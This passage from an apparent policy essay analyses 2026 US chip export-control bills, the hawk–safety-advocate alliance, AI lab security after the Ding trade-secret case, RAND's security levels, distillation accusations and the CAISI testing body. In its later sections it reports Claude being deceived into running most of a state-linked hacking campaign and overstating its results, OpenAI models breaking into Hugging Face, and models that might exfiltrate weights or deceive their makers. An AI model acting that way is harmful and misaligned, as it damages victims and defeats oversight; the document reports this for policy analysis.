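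In November 2026 Mast had to publish confidential records to show which Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s. Under his bill, Congress would have received those names at least a month before each approval.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, despite opposition from Sacks and Nvidia. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists the bill's outside supporters as FDD Action, American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Mast later submitted an amendment to attach a version of the bill to the House's defence bill.

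The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced in April, is more complicated. It divides chips into two tiers, "covered" and "restricted".

| Subject | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Seven Republicans | Three Republicans and three Democrats |
| Blackwell-class chips | Same rules as weaker chips | A separate "restricted" tier |
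| H200-class chips | Licence, with 30 days' notice to Congress | Licence, with 30 days' notice, or 60 in late summer |
| Blocking a sale | Joint resolution, as for arms sales | The section on notice provides no such procedure |
| Required plan | A national security strategy on chip access | An "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" |

The restricted tier begins at a processing score of 21,000, as in the January rule, so the H200 falls in the lower tier. But the restricted tier also includes any data-centre chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 with a score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia therefore couldn't sell China a new chip designed to score just under 21,000.

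Both bills, as introduced, would have cancelled every existing licence to sell these chips to China. The Commerce Department would then have had to refuse new licences until two weeks after it sent Congress the required plan. That would have undone the H200 approvals, at least for a time. But the House bill set no deadline for the plan, so the length of the freeze would have depended on when the department chose to send it.

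The Senate version was much easier for Trump to accept because it would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China, and he already opposed those sales. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks had been asking for something the White House didn't want. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy".

### Chipmaking equipment and rented chips

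Huang's usual objection to export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. The hawks' answer is the MATCH Act, which would make that harder by restricting China's access to chipmaking tools.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls have kept extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China. But Chinese factories have the older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, and they can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. Most of these machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other important tools. The MATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Pete Ricketts, would give American officials a period to negotiate matching restrictions with allied governments. After that, the administration would have to apply American controls to the foreign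 companies directly. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have a reason to resist.

Opponents say that the earlier controls have already helped Chinese suppliers. A former congressman, writing in Townhall, blames the Biden-era controls for the rise in Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. But those figures measure the number of chips, not their computing power, and Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Beijing was also holding back imports of H200s that Washington had approved, so Chinese policy is responsible for some of Huawei's growth.

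The safety case for the MATCH Act is stronger than the case for the GAIN AI Act. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, an American company may well buy it, whereas stopping a Chinese factory from making a chip reduces the world's supply. Someone who wants to slow the spread of powerful AI should therefore prefer limits on chipmaking tools to limits on chip sales. But a country that makes no advanced chips has less to give up in a treaty, and may resent being kept in that position.

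Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad without importing any. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would extend export controls to these rentals. Nvidia was one of the strongest lobbyists against restricting them, according to a report in The Information cited in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The administration did not take Nvidia's side this time. On 9 November 2026 Mast revealed that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its own rule to keep Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the department to do this, which is unusual because the department has its own export agency. His report fits an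 opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, which says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led criticism of Howard Lutnick's enforcement of the controls.

Remote access divides hawks from some safety advocates more than anything else in the package. The Silicon Ranch essay proposes letting Chinese companies rent chips under supervision, which works only while they use American-owned data centres. If they train on Huawei chips at home, nobody outside China can watch for dangerous work. The proposal is compatible with requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but not with an outright ban on remote access.

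### The letter of 17 June 2026

The most direct evidence that the two camps worked together is FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. It requests five measures in the defence bill. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) matches these to existing bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a bill to punish foreign companies that copy American models by distillation.

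The letter has 22 signatories. A few are hard to classify, and the table goes by what each person or organisation mainly works on.

| Group | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2 | Eric Gastfriend (Americans for Responsible Innovation), Brendan Steinhauser (The Alliance for Secure AI) |
| China hawks and conservative defence analysts | 14 | Alexandria Paolozzi Moore (FDD Action); Josh Birenbaum, Mark Montgomery, Leah Siskind and Craig Singleton (Foundation for Defense of Democracies); Michael Sobolik, Bill Drexel and David Feith (Hudson Institute); Dan Blumenthal (American Enterprise Institute); Autumn Dorsey (Heritage Foundation); Carrie Filipetti (Vandenberg Coalition); Liza Tobin (Jamestown Foundation); Chris McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations); James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting) |
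| Others | 6 | Samuel Hammond and Daniel King (Foundation for American Innovation), Divyansh Kaushik (American Policy Ventures), Scott Cooper (With Honor Action), Jon Toomey (Coalition for a Prosperous America), Josh Hodges (former adviser to the Speaker) |

Hammond and King could arguably be counted as safety advocates, because their foundation used to receive Open Philanthropy money for work on AI safety. That would bring the safety advocates to four. Hodges, who advised the Speaker on national security, could as easily be counted as a hawk. On any reasonable count, the hawks are a large majority.

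The signatories gave their affiliations only for identification, so signing didn't commit their employers. Gastfriend's organisation, however, had already endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act under its own name.

A joint letter is better evidence of an alliance than a list of endorsements, because everyone who signs it accepts the same reasons. This letter gives the hawks' reasons, citing the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions, the Chinese army's plans for AI and an American lead that China could erase. It warns that erasing the lead would make "the race far harder to win". It doesn't mention accidents, loss of control or model testing. Gastfriend and Steinhauser also signed a request to ban Chinese-affiliated companies from renting advanced American computing power, which rules out letting them rent it under supervision.

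The two organisations may have thought it worthwhile to leave the risk of losing control of AI out of the letter. It was written for congressional leaders who had to get a defence bill past a Republican White House, and raising that risk would not have helped. But because of the omission, legislators who read the letter learned only that two more organisations wanted to beat China.

### What changed in 2026

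The bills were advancing before the Nvidia scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with support from both parties. Punchbowl News then reported, in a piece that Senator Jim Banks (2026) reproduced in mid-July, that all three would go into the Senate's main package of changes to the defence bill. It called this a victory for the China hawks.

Yet the GAIN AI Act had reached a similar stage in October 2025, and Nvidia responded the same way in 2026. In late September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD pressed the administration to get the restrictions removed, according to a Politico report described in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their main target was the AI OVERWATCH Act. The companies still had good access to Trump. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had just sat at his table at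 a state dinner for Xi Jinping.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and the new members were due to take their seats on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, said on 9 November that he strongly supported the chip provisions, although Loomer had warned in January that a House under him might approve sales to China. If Republican leaders dropped the bills in December, Democrats could write their own the following month. Trump was also less able to resist. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), said the president wanted the higher military spending in the defence bill and money for the war in Iran. West thought Trump would have to sign almost anything that came with them.

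US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, since 2024 over suspected chip smuggling, which it denies.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he lost his job, following interventions by Trump and Vice President JD Vance, as WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports. On 1 December House investigators questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours. According to Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who was present, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This damaged his case against the Chip Security Act in particular, because he had told reporters in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

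Many of the politicians who cited the scandal were already on the hawks' side. Banks, Warren and Ricketts all used it to argue for bills they had sponsored months earlier. Ricketts even cited Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act, although the act deals with chipmaking machines and Megaspeed's business was buying chips.

Its effect is more likely to show among Republican leaders. The Business Times contrasts the silence of most Republicans in 2025 with their leaders' statements in November 2026, when Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus for restrictions and Senate leader John Thune said new limits were highly probable. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. Withholding it that morning could have made him look as if he was protecting Nvidia. But he hasn't given his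 reasons publicly, and Johnson and Thune may have been responding to their party's recent election loss.

The White House's change of position was probably more important than any of these. It had backed Nvidia's campaign in 2025, but by 9 November 2026 its officials had contributed text to one bill and technical advice on another, though Trump had not endorsed either. Such drafting takes time, so they may well have started before the scandal. Trump later used his influence to get Huang reinstated, and there is no sign that he made a similar effort to stop the bills. Steinhauser predicted a bargain in which Trump would get Huang back and Congress would get more control over chips. Events fit that prediction, but nobody has produced evidence of an explicit deal.

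### The December agreement

As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills, but had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. What is known about the terms comes mainly from Eastland's unnamed sources:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class and better chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.
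- Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have prohibited this maintenance altogether.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would last 18 months in the version included in the Senate's defence bill, according to Banks's summary, which agrees with Eastland. Some accounts can leave the impression that the ban is permanent. For example, FDD Action (2026) wrote in April that the Act would "codify" Trump's prohibition, and its summary gave no end date. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028, while Trump is still president. After that, a president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips might need only to change a regulation.

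Other points will remain unclear until the text appears. The Business Times wrote in early December that the bill would let Congress block licences, but the Senate version's section on notice does not include that power. The bill may also no longer include the clause cancelling existing licences. That clause would matter less than it once did because Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

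Much of the package would put into law what the government or Nvidia already does. Trump already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China, the Commerce Department already restricts remote access, and Nvidia has begun to require tracking for some customers. The largest new restriction is on chipmaking equipment. The rest would mainly protect the hawks against another sudden reversal by the president, like his decision to allow H200 sales to China.

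Tracking would not solve every problem either. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. Tracking might not have flagged those chips, because they could have been in the country their licence named.

### The safety groups' share of the credit

Safety groups supported the chip bills throughout. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate in 2025. When Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, his committee named only three outside supporters, and the group was one of them. Its director also signed the letter in June 2026. Mast was fighting his own party's White House, and support from a group that also worked with Democrats helped him show that China hawks were not the only ones backing his bill.

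But the safety groups' support was much the same in the year the hawks lost and the year they won, so it can't explain the difference. The elections, the scandal and the White House's new position explain it better. A bill that passes its committee by 42 votes to 2 doesn't depend on a couple of small advocacy organisations, and the sponsors of all three bills had their own reasons to restrict China. The package would probably have got this far without them, though perhaps with fewer early supporters.

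They also had little visible influence on the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Senate bill requires the government to write a plan "to win the artificial intelligence race", but doesn't require the Commerce Department to consider whether a buyer might train a model it can't control. Americans for Responsible Innovation didn't publicly complain about this when the Senate took up the bills. In the group's July statement, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco welcomed the bills as a way of "protecting America's competitive edge in AI".

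AI safety advocates have a stronger claim to credit for the Chip Security Act than for the other measures. Researchers close to the safety movement supplied much of the evidence that smuggling was a large problem and that location checks were feasible. Without this evidence, Cotton and Huizenga might still have proposed some kind of tracking, but they would have had a harder time answering Nvidia's claim that tracking couldn't be done.

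## Espionage and the case for securing AI laboratories

Export controls and location checks do not protect American AI companies' secrets. A rival that copies a leading company's code, chip designs or finished models saves years of work. China hawks and safety advocates therefore both want AI laboratories to improve their security. In one of the best-documented thefts, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese start-ups.

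### The Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped its data centres run AI on graphics chips. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he took the files. He avoided Google's monitoring of transfers out of its network by copying text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023. Less than a month after he began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to make software for training large AI models. He later sent colleagues there a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

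In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not search his network history until it learned, three weeks later, that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The search revealed the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Security cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

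The indictment lists seven categories of stolen secrets, covering the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for connecting graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None includes model weights, so Ding's buyers could not have used the files to run a Google model. But the files could have helped a Chinese company design chips or get more out of the ones it had. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google wanted some of the chip designs partly to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Chinese companies under export controls have an even stronger reason to reduce theirs.

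In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced that Ding had been charged with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A year later, prosecutors raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, repeated this and suggested that the case could guide future enforcement.

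In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, mainly because of timing. Prosecutors had a slide presentation that cited China's national AI policies, an application to a government talent programme and a memo about selling services to state bodies, but all of these dated from November and December 2023, months after the main thefts had ended. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no sign that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official, or that his Chinese colleagues worked for the state.

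The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too low for such a serious theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

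The State Department has nevertheless continued to treat the case as a foreign policy matter. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. Beijing expressed "firm opposition", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. The indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital, so the denial may depend on which company signed and whether it paid.

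### RAND's five security levels

The founding text on protecting model weights is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. By then, RAND had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Jeff Alstott, a co-author, had circulated in Washington a year earlier a plan for licensing advanced AI, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, helped write the interim version of the report.

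The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts nine categories, including running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords or other credentials, breaking into a building, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Companies also have to guard weights in several settings, since they use them for training, research and serving customers. The researchers warn, in a passage quoted in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, that a company very well defended against one kind of attack may still be highly vulnerable to another.

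The researchers then ask which attackers could use each method. They define five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
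| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At Level 5, laboratory staff would train and study models on networks with no connection to the outside world. Special hardware would hold the weights and let people use the model without reading them. Any connection to customers would have a physical limit on how much data could leave. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach this level in 2024 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

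The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit a second, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. The limit is harder to keep for a popular product. If 100,000 customers each receive 250 characters a second, the company has to let out 25 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in less than a day.

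This defence would not have stopped Ding. The roughly 2,000 pages he took would be about 6 megabytes as plain text, which even the 1-megabit connection could carry in under a minute. RAND's second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), covers this kind of knowledge, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways to steal it. Much of it is in people's heads, and an employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that some of the industry's "$100 million secrets" are a few lines of code.

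### How secure the laboratories are

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed to stop criminals and most insiders, but did not claim it could stop a state's most sophisticated attacks. This is roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in 2025 and recommended level 3 or 4 for future models that could greatly speed up AI research. The recommendation doesn't show what security the company had in place.

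By 2026 no leading laboratory had publicly claimed to meet level 5. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, it cited RAND's view that this level was not yet possible, and gave it as an example of a protection that no company could provide alone. In July, RAND was more encouraging about the lower levels, reporting that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures those levels require. This is difficult to check, because outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies disclose, and laboratories have a good reason not to publish the details of their defences.

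Past breaches are a reason for caution. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

### How advocates took the case to Washington

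In March 2024, a small consultancy called Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that linked the fear that AI would be stolen to the fear that people would lose control of it. The State Department had paid for the work but said the report did not represent the government's views. *Defense in Depth* warned that AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction, and it gave about equal weight to the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. It recommended better security at laboratories, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, and a new agency to license the most advanced systems. It also suggested that publishing the weights of a powerful model might deserve a prison sentence.

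That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the laboratories were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He cited Ding, who had used a note-taking application to get past Google's defences, although Google probably had the best security in the industry. He thought research secrets would matter more than weights for the next year or two, because a rival with better methods could train a far stronger model on the same chips. Eventually, he argued, laboratories would need physically isolated data centres, strict staff vetting and government help.

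His safety argument was that theft would destroy the American lead, and with it any chance to slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on control. This assumes that the United States should reach advanced AI first. RAND's work does not rely on that assumption, because anyone worried that a careless group might steal a dangerous model already has enough reason to secure the weights.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about poor security, and that this contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

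The government had begun to act before either work appeared. Biden's October 2023 executive order, for which RAND had supplied recommendations, required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race", at which Helen Toner testified. A month later, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting AI from foreign theft. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told security agencies to help American developers defend themselves against hackers and disloyal employees.

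A 2025 California law by state senator Scott Wiener requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, along with their other safety practices. The public can then hold companies to what they publish, whereas the federal measures would give companies advice and intelligence. Federal politicians took up Gladstone's proposals for protection against theft quite readily, but they did not adopt its cap on training, which would have restricted American companies even if China had stolen nothing.

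### Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. They told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

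Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other investigators check its account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating its open-source competitors out of existence. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the report and China opposes hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify about the campaign.

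Anthropic's claim that hackers used Claude to break into companies is easy to believe, since Anthropic could see its customers' activity and had little to gain from admitting this. Outsiders have much less reason to be sure about the Chinese state's role. The hackers stole nothing from Anthropic. They used an ordinary product through ordinary accounts, so level 5 security for the weights would not have stopped them. The episode does offer one reason to protect weights, which is that Anthropic found the campaign and shut it down because it could watch what users did with Claude, and nobody could have done that with a stolen copy.

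### The accusations of distillation

American companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still doing this and disguising the source of its requests. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

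The White House has since accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. This is the most official support any of these accusations has received, but the public can't tell whether officials had their own evidence or relied on what the companies told them. China's commerce ministry answered in general terms in October 2026, when it responded to the sanctions in the Ding case. It credited China's progress in AI to long-term research and said this progress had nothing to do with the "so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", the Associated Press reports.

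Even if Anthropic counted correctly, it is hard to know how much the Chinese companies gained. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its own R1 model. By that standard, a model could learn a great deal from 13 million exchanges, but 150,000 looks more like an experiment or help with a narrow task. The quality of the exchanges also matters, and Anthropic published only a few examples.

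Critics also object to calling this theft. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get round its refusal to serve them. But they obtained the kind of answers it sells to other customers, not its weights or code. American laboratories trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. It also had a policy interest in the accusation, which it used to argue for tighter chip controls on the grounds that large-scale distillation takes a lot of computing power.

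Distillation also matters to safety advocates because a model trained on Claude's answers may acquire some of Claude's abilities without its refusals to help with weapons or cyber-attacks. Securing the model's weights doesn't prevent this. A company has to detect suspicious customers, verify customers' identities, or hide the model's reasoning from all users. The bill to punish foreign companies for distillation, which the joint letter of June 2026 had requested, isn't among the three now attached to the defence bill.

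### What protection against theft leaves out

A laboratory with perfect defences against China could still build a model that harms people. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI itself was running them. A hawk who wants to protect an American lead may regard this kind of harm as a separate problem, but for a safety advocate it is the main one.

Some of RAND's measures would help against both thieves and a misbehaving model. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would have to move the same 2 terabytes as a thief, and would run into the same limit on outgoing data. Isolated networks would also make it harder for a model to attack other organisations during a test. But a model can do serious damage without copying its weights. To be useful, it needs permission to write code, send messages or operate other software, and it could misuse any of these.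 A cyber-attack can involve sending far less data than the model itself contains, so a limit on outgoing data may not stop it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to want better security, since it protects their property. Security is therefore easier to agree on than limits on training or a duty to shut a model down. A laboratory can support the shared agenda on theft without accepting new restrictions on what it builds.

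### Suspicion and secrecy

The most personal harm falls on researchers of Chinese origin. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors brought a series of cases against such academics, most of which failed, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. In a separate case, prosecutors charged Haoyang Yu, a Chinese-born American chip designer, with 21 crimes, but he was convicted only of possessing a stolen design. The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023) reports that the judge agreed there had been "implicit bias" in the case but refused to dismiss it.

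Ding's judge, Chhabria, had a similar worry. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He later rejected a claim that they had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. He had no doubt that Ding was a thief, and at sentencing he called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The evidence of theft was therefore strong, but suspicion about China may still have influenced the decision to treat it as espionage.

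Suspicion of researchers from China could also weaken the American lead that hawks want to protect. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. If suspicion drove many of them away, they would take more knowledge with them than Ding could have copied into files.

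Supporters of better security can reply that most of RAND's measures apply to every employee. A rule that two people must approve access to weights applies regardless of where they were born. In the Ding case, Google failed to notice a year of unusual uploads, and better monitoring would have caught anyone who did the same. This reply works well for technical controls but less well for background checks, which Aschenbrenner wanted and in which foreign relatives and travel often count as warning signs.

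Secrecy may be the more serious drawback for safety advocates. They want outside experts to test models, employees to report dangers, and companies to publish what they learn about controlling AI. Protecting model weights interferes with these only a little, because a company can let testers query a model, or study it on the company's own secure computers, without giving them a copy. Protecting research methods interferes much more. If a laboratory divides its staff into small groups that each know only their own part of a project, fewer people can notice that the whole project is becoming dangerous. Secrecy also gives the laboratory a ready excuse for refusing to answer questions from outsiders.

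One answer is to give inspectors with security clearances access to the laboratories' secrets, and to legally protect employees who report dangers to these inspectors. But the public would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see, and it would matter a great deal whether the inspectors were looking for Chinese spies or for models that evade control.

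## Government testing of AI models as a national security task

A team at the Commerce Department tests new AI models, often before their release, and is the closest thing the United States has to an inspector of AI laboratories. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept most of its testing work and also told it to assess foreign models. Safety advocates therefore kept an institution they wanted, and the changes suited the China hawks.

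### From Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its original purpose, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), was to understand the risks of AI systems and advise on reducing them. In 2024 it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the institute's testing group, which had experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. One of the group's aims was to strengthen American leadership in AI, so the security framing predates Trump's return to office.

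Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the new name in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then gave CAISI a list of mostly national security tasks. Carvao (2025) wrote the next day that the language was somewhat contradictory.

CAISI would still write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. Its tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also told it to compare American models with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign AI, and work with other parts of Commerce, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

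The list does not include loss of control. The closest item is a search for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A safety advocate would want the same search in American models, because a model might learn to deceive its makers without a foreign government's help.

Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and took this as a sign of bipartisan support. That was a fair description of the tests for hacking and weapons, but it left out the new work on foreign competition. It was also convenient for the group, which needed Republican votes.

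### The British change of name

Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change", but the announcement also removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. It added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. eWeek called this a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which had covered all the risks of AI, including harm to society.

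The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to the turn towards defence. It argued that using frontier models in military and intelligence work creates security risks of its own, because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack. A testing body that works closely with the defence ministry may find it awkward to report that the ministry's systems are unsafe.

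However, Kyle kept the concern that matters most to safety advocates. Ten days after the Munich speech, he told Parliament that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). He also said the institute would test models "wherever they come from". Both governments adopted the language of security, but Kyle's version, unlike Lutnick's, explicitly included AI acting without human direction.

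### The DeepSeek evaluation

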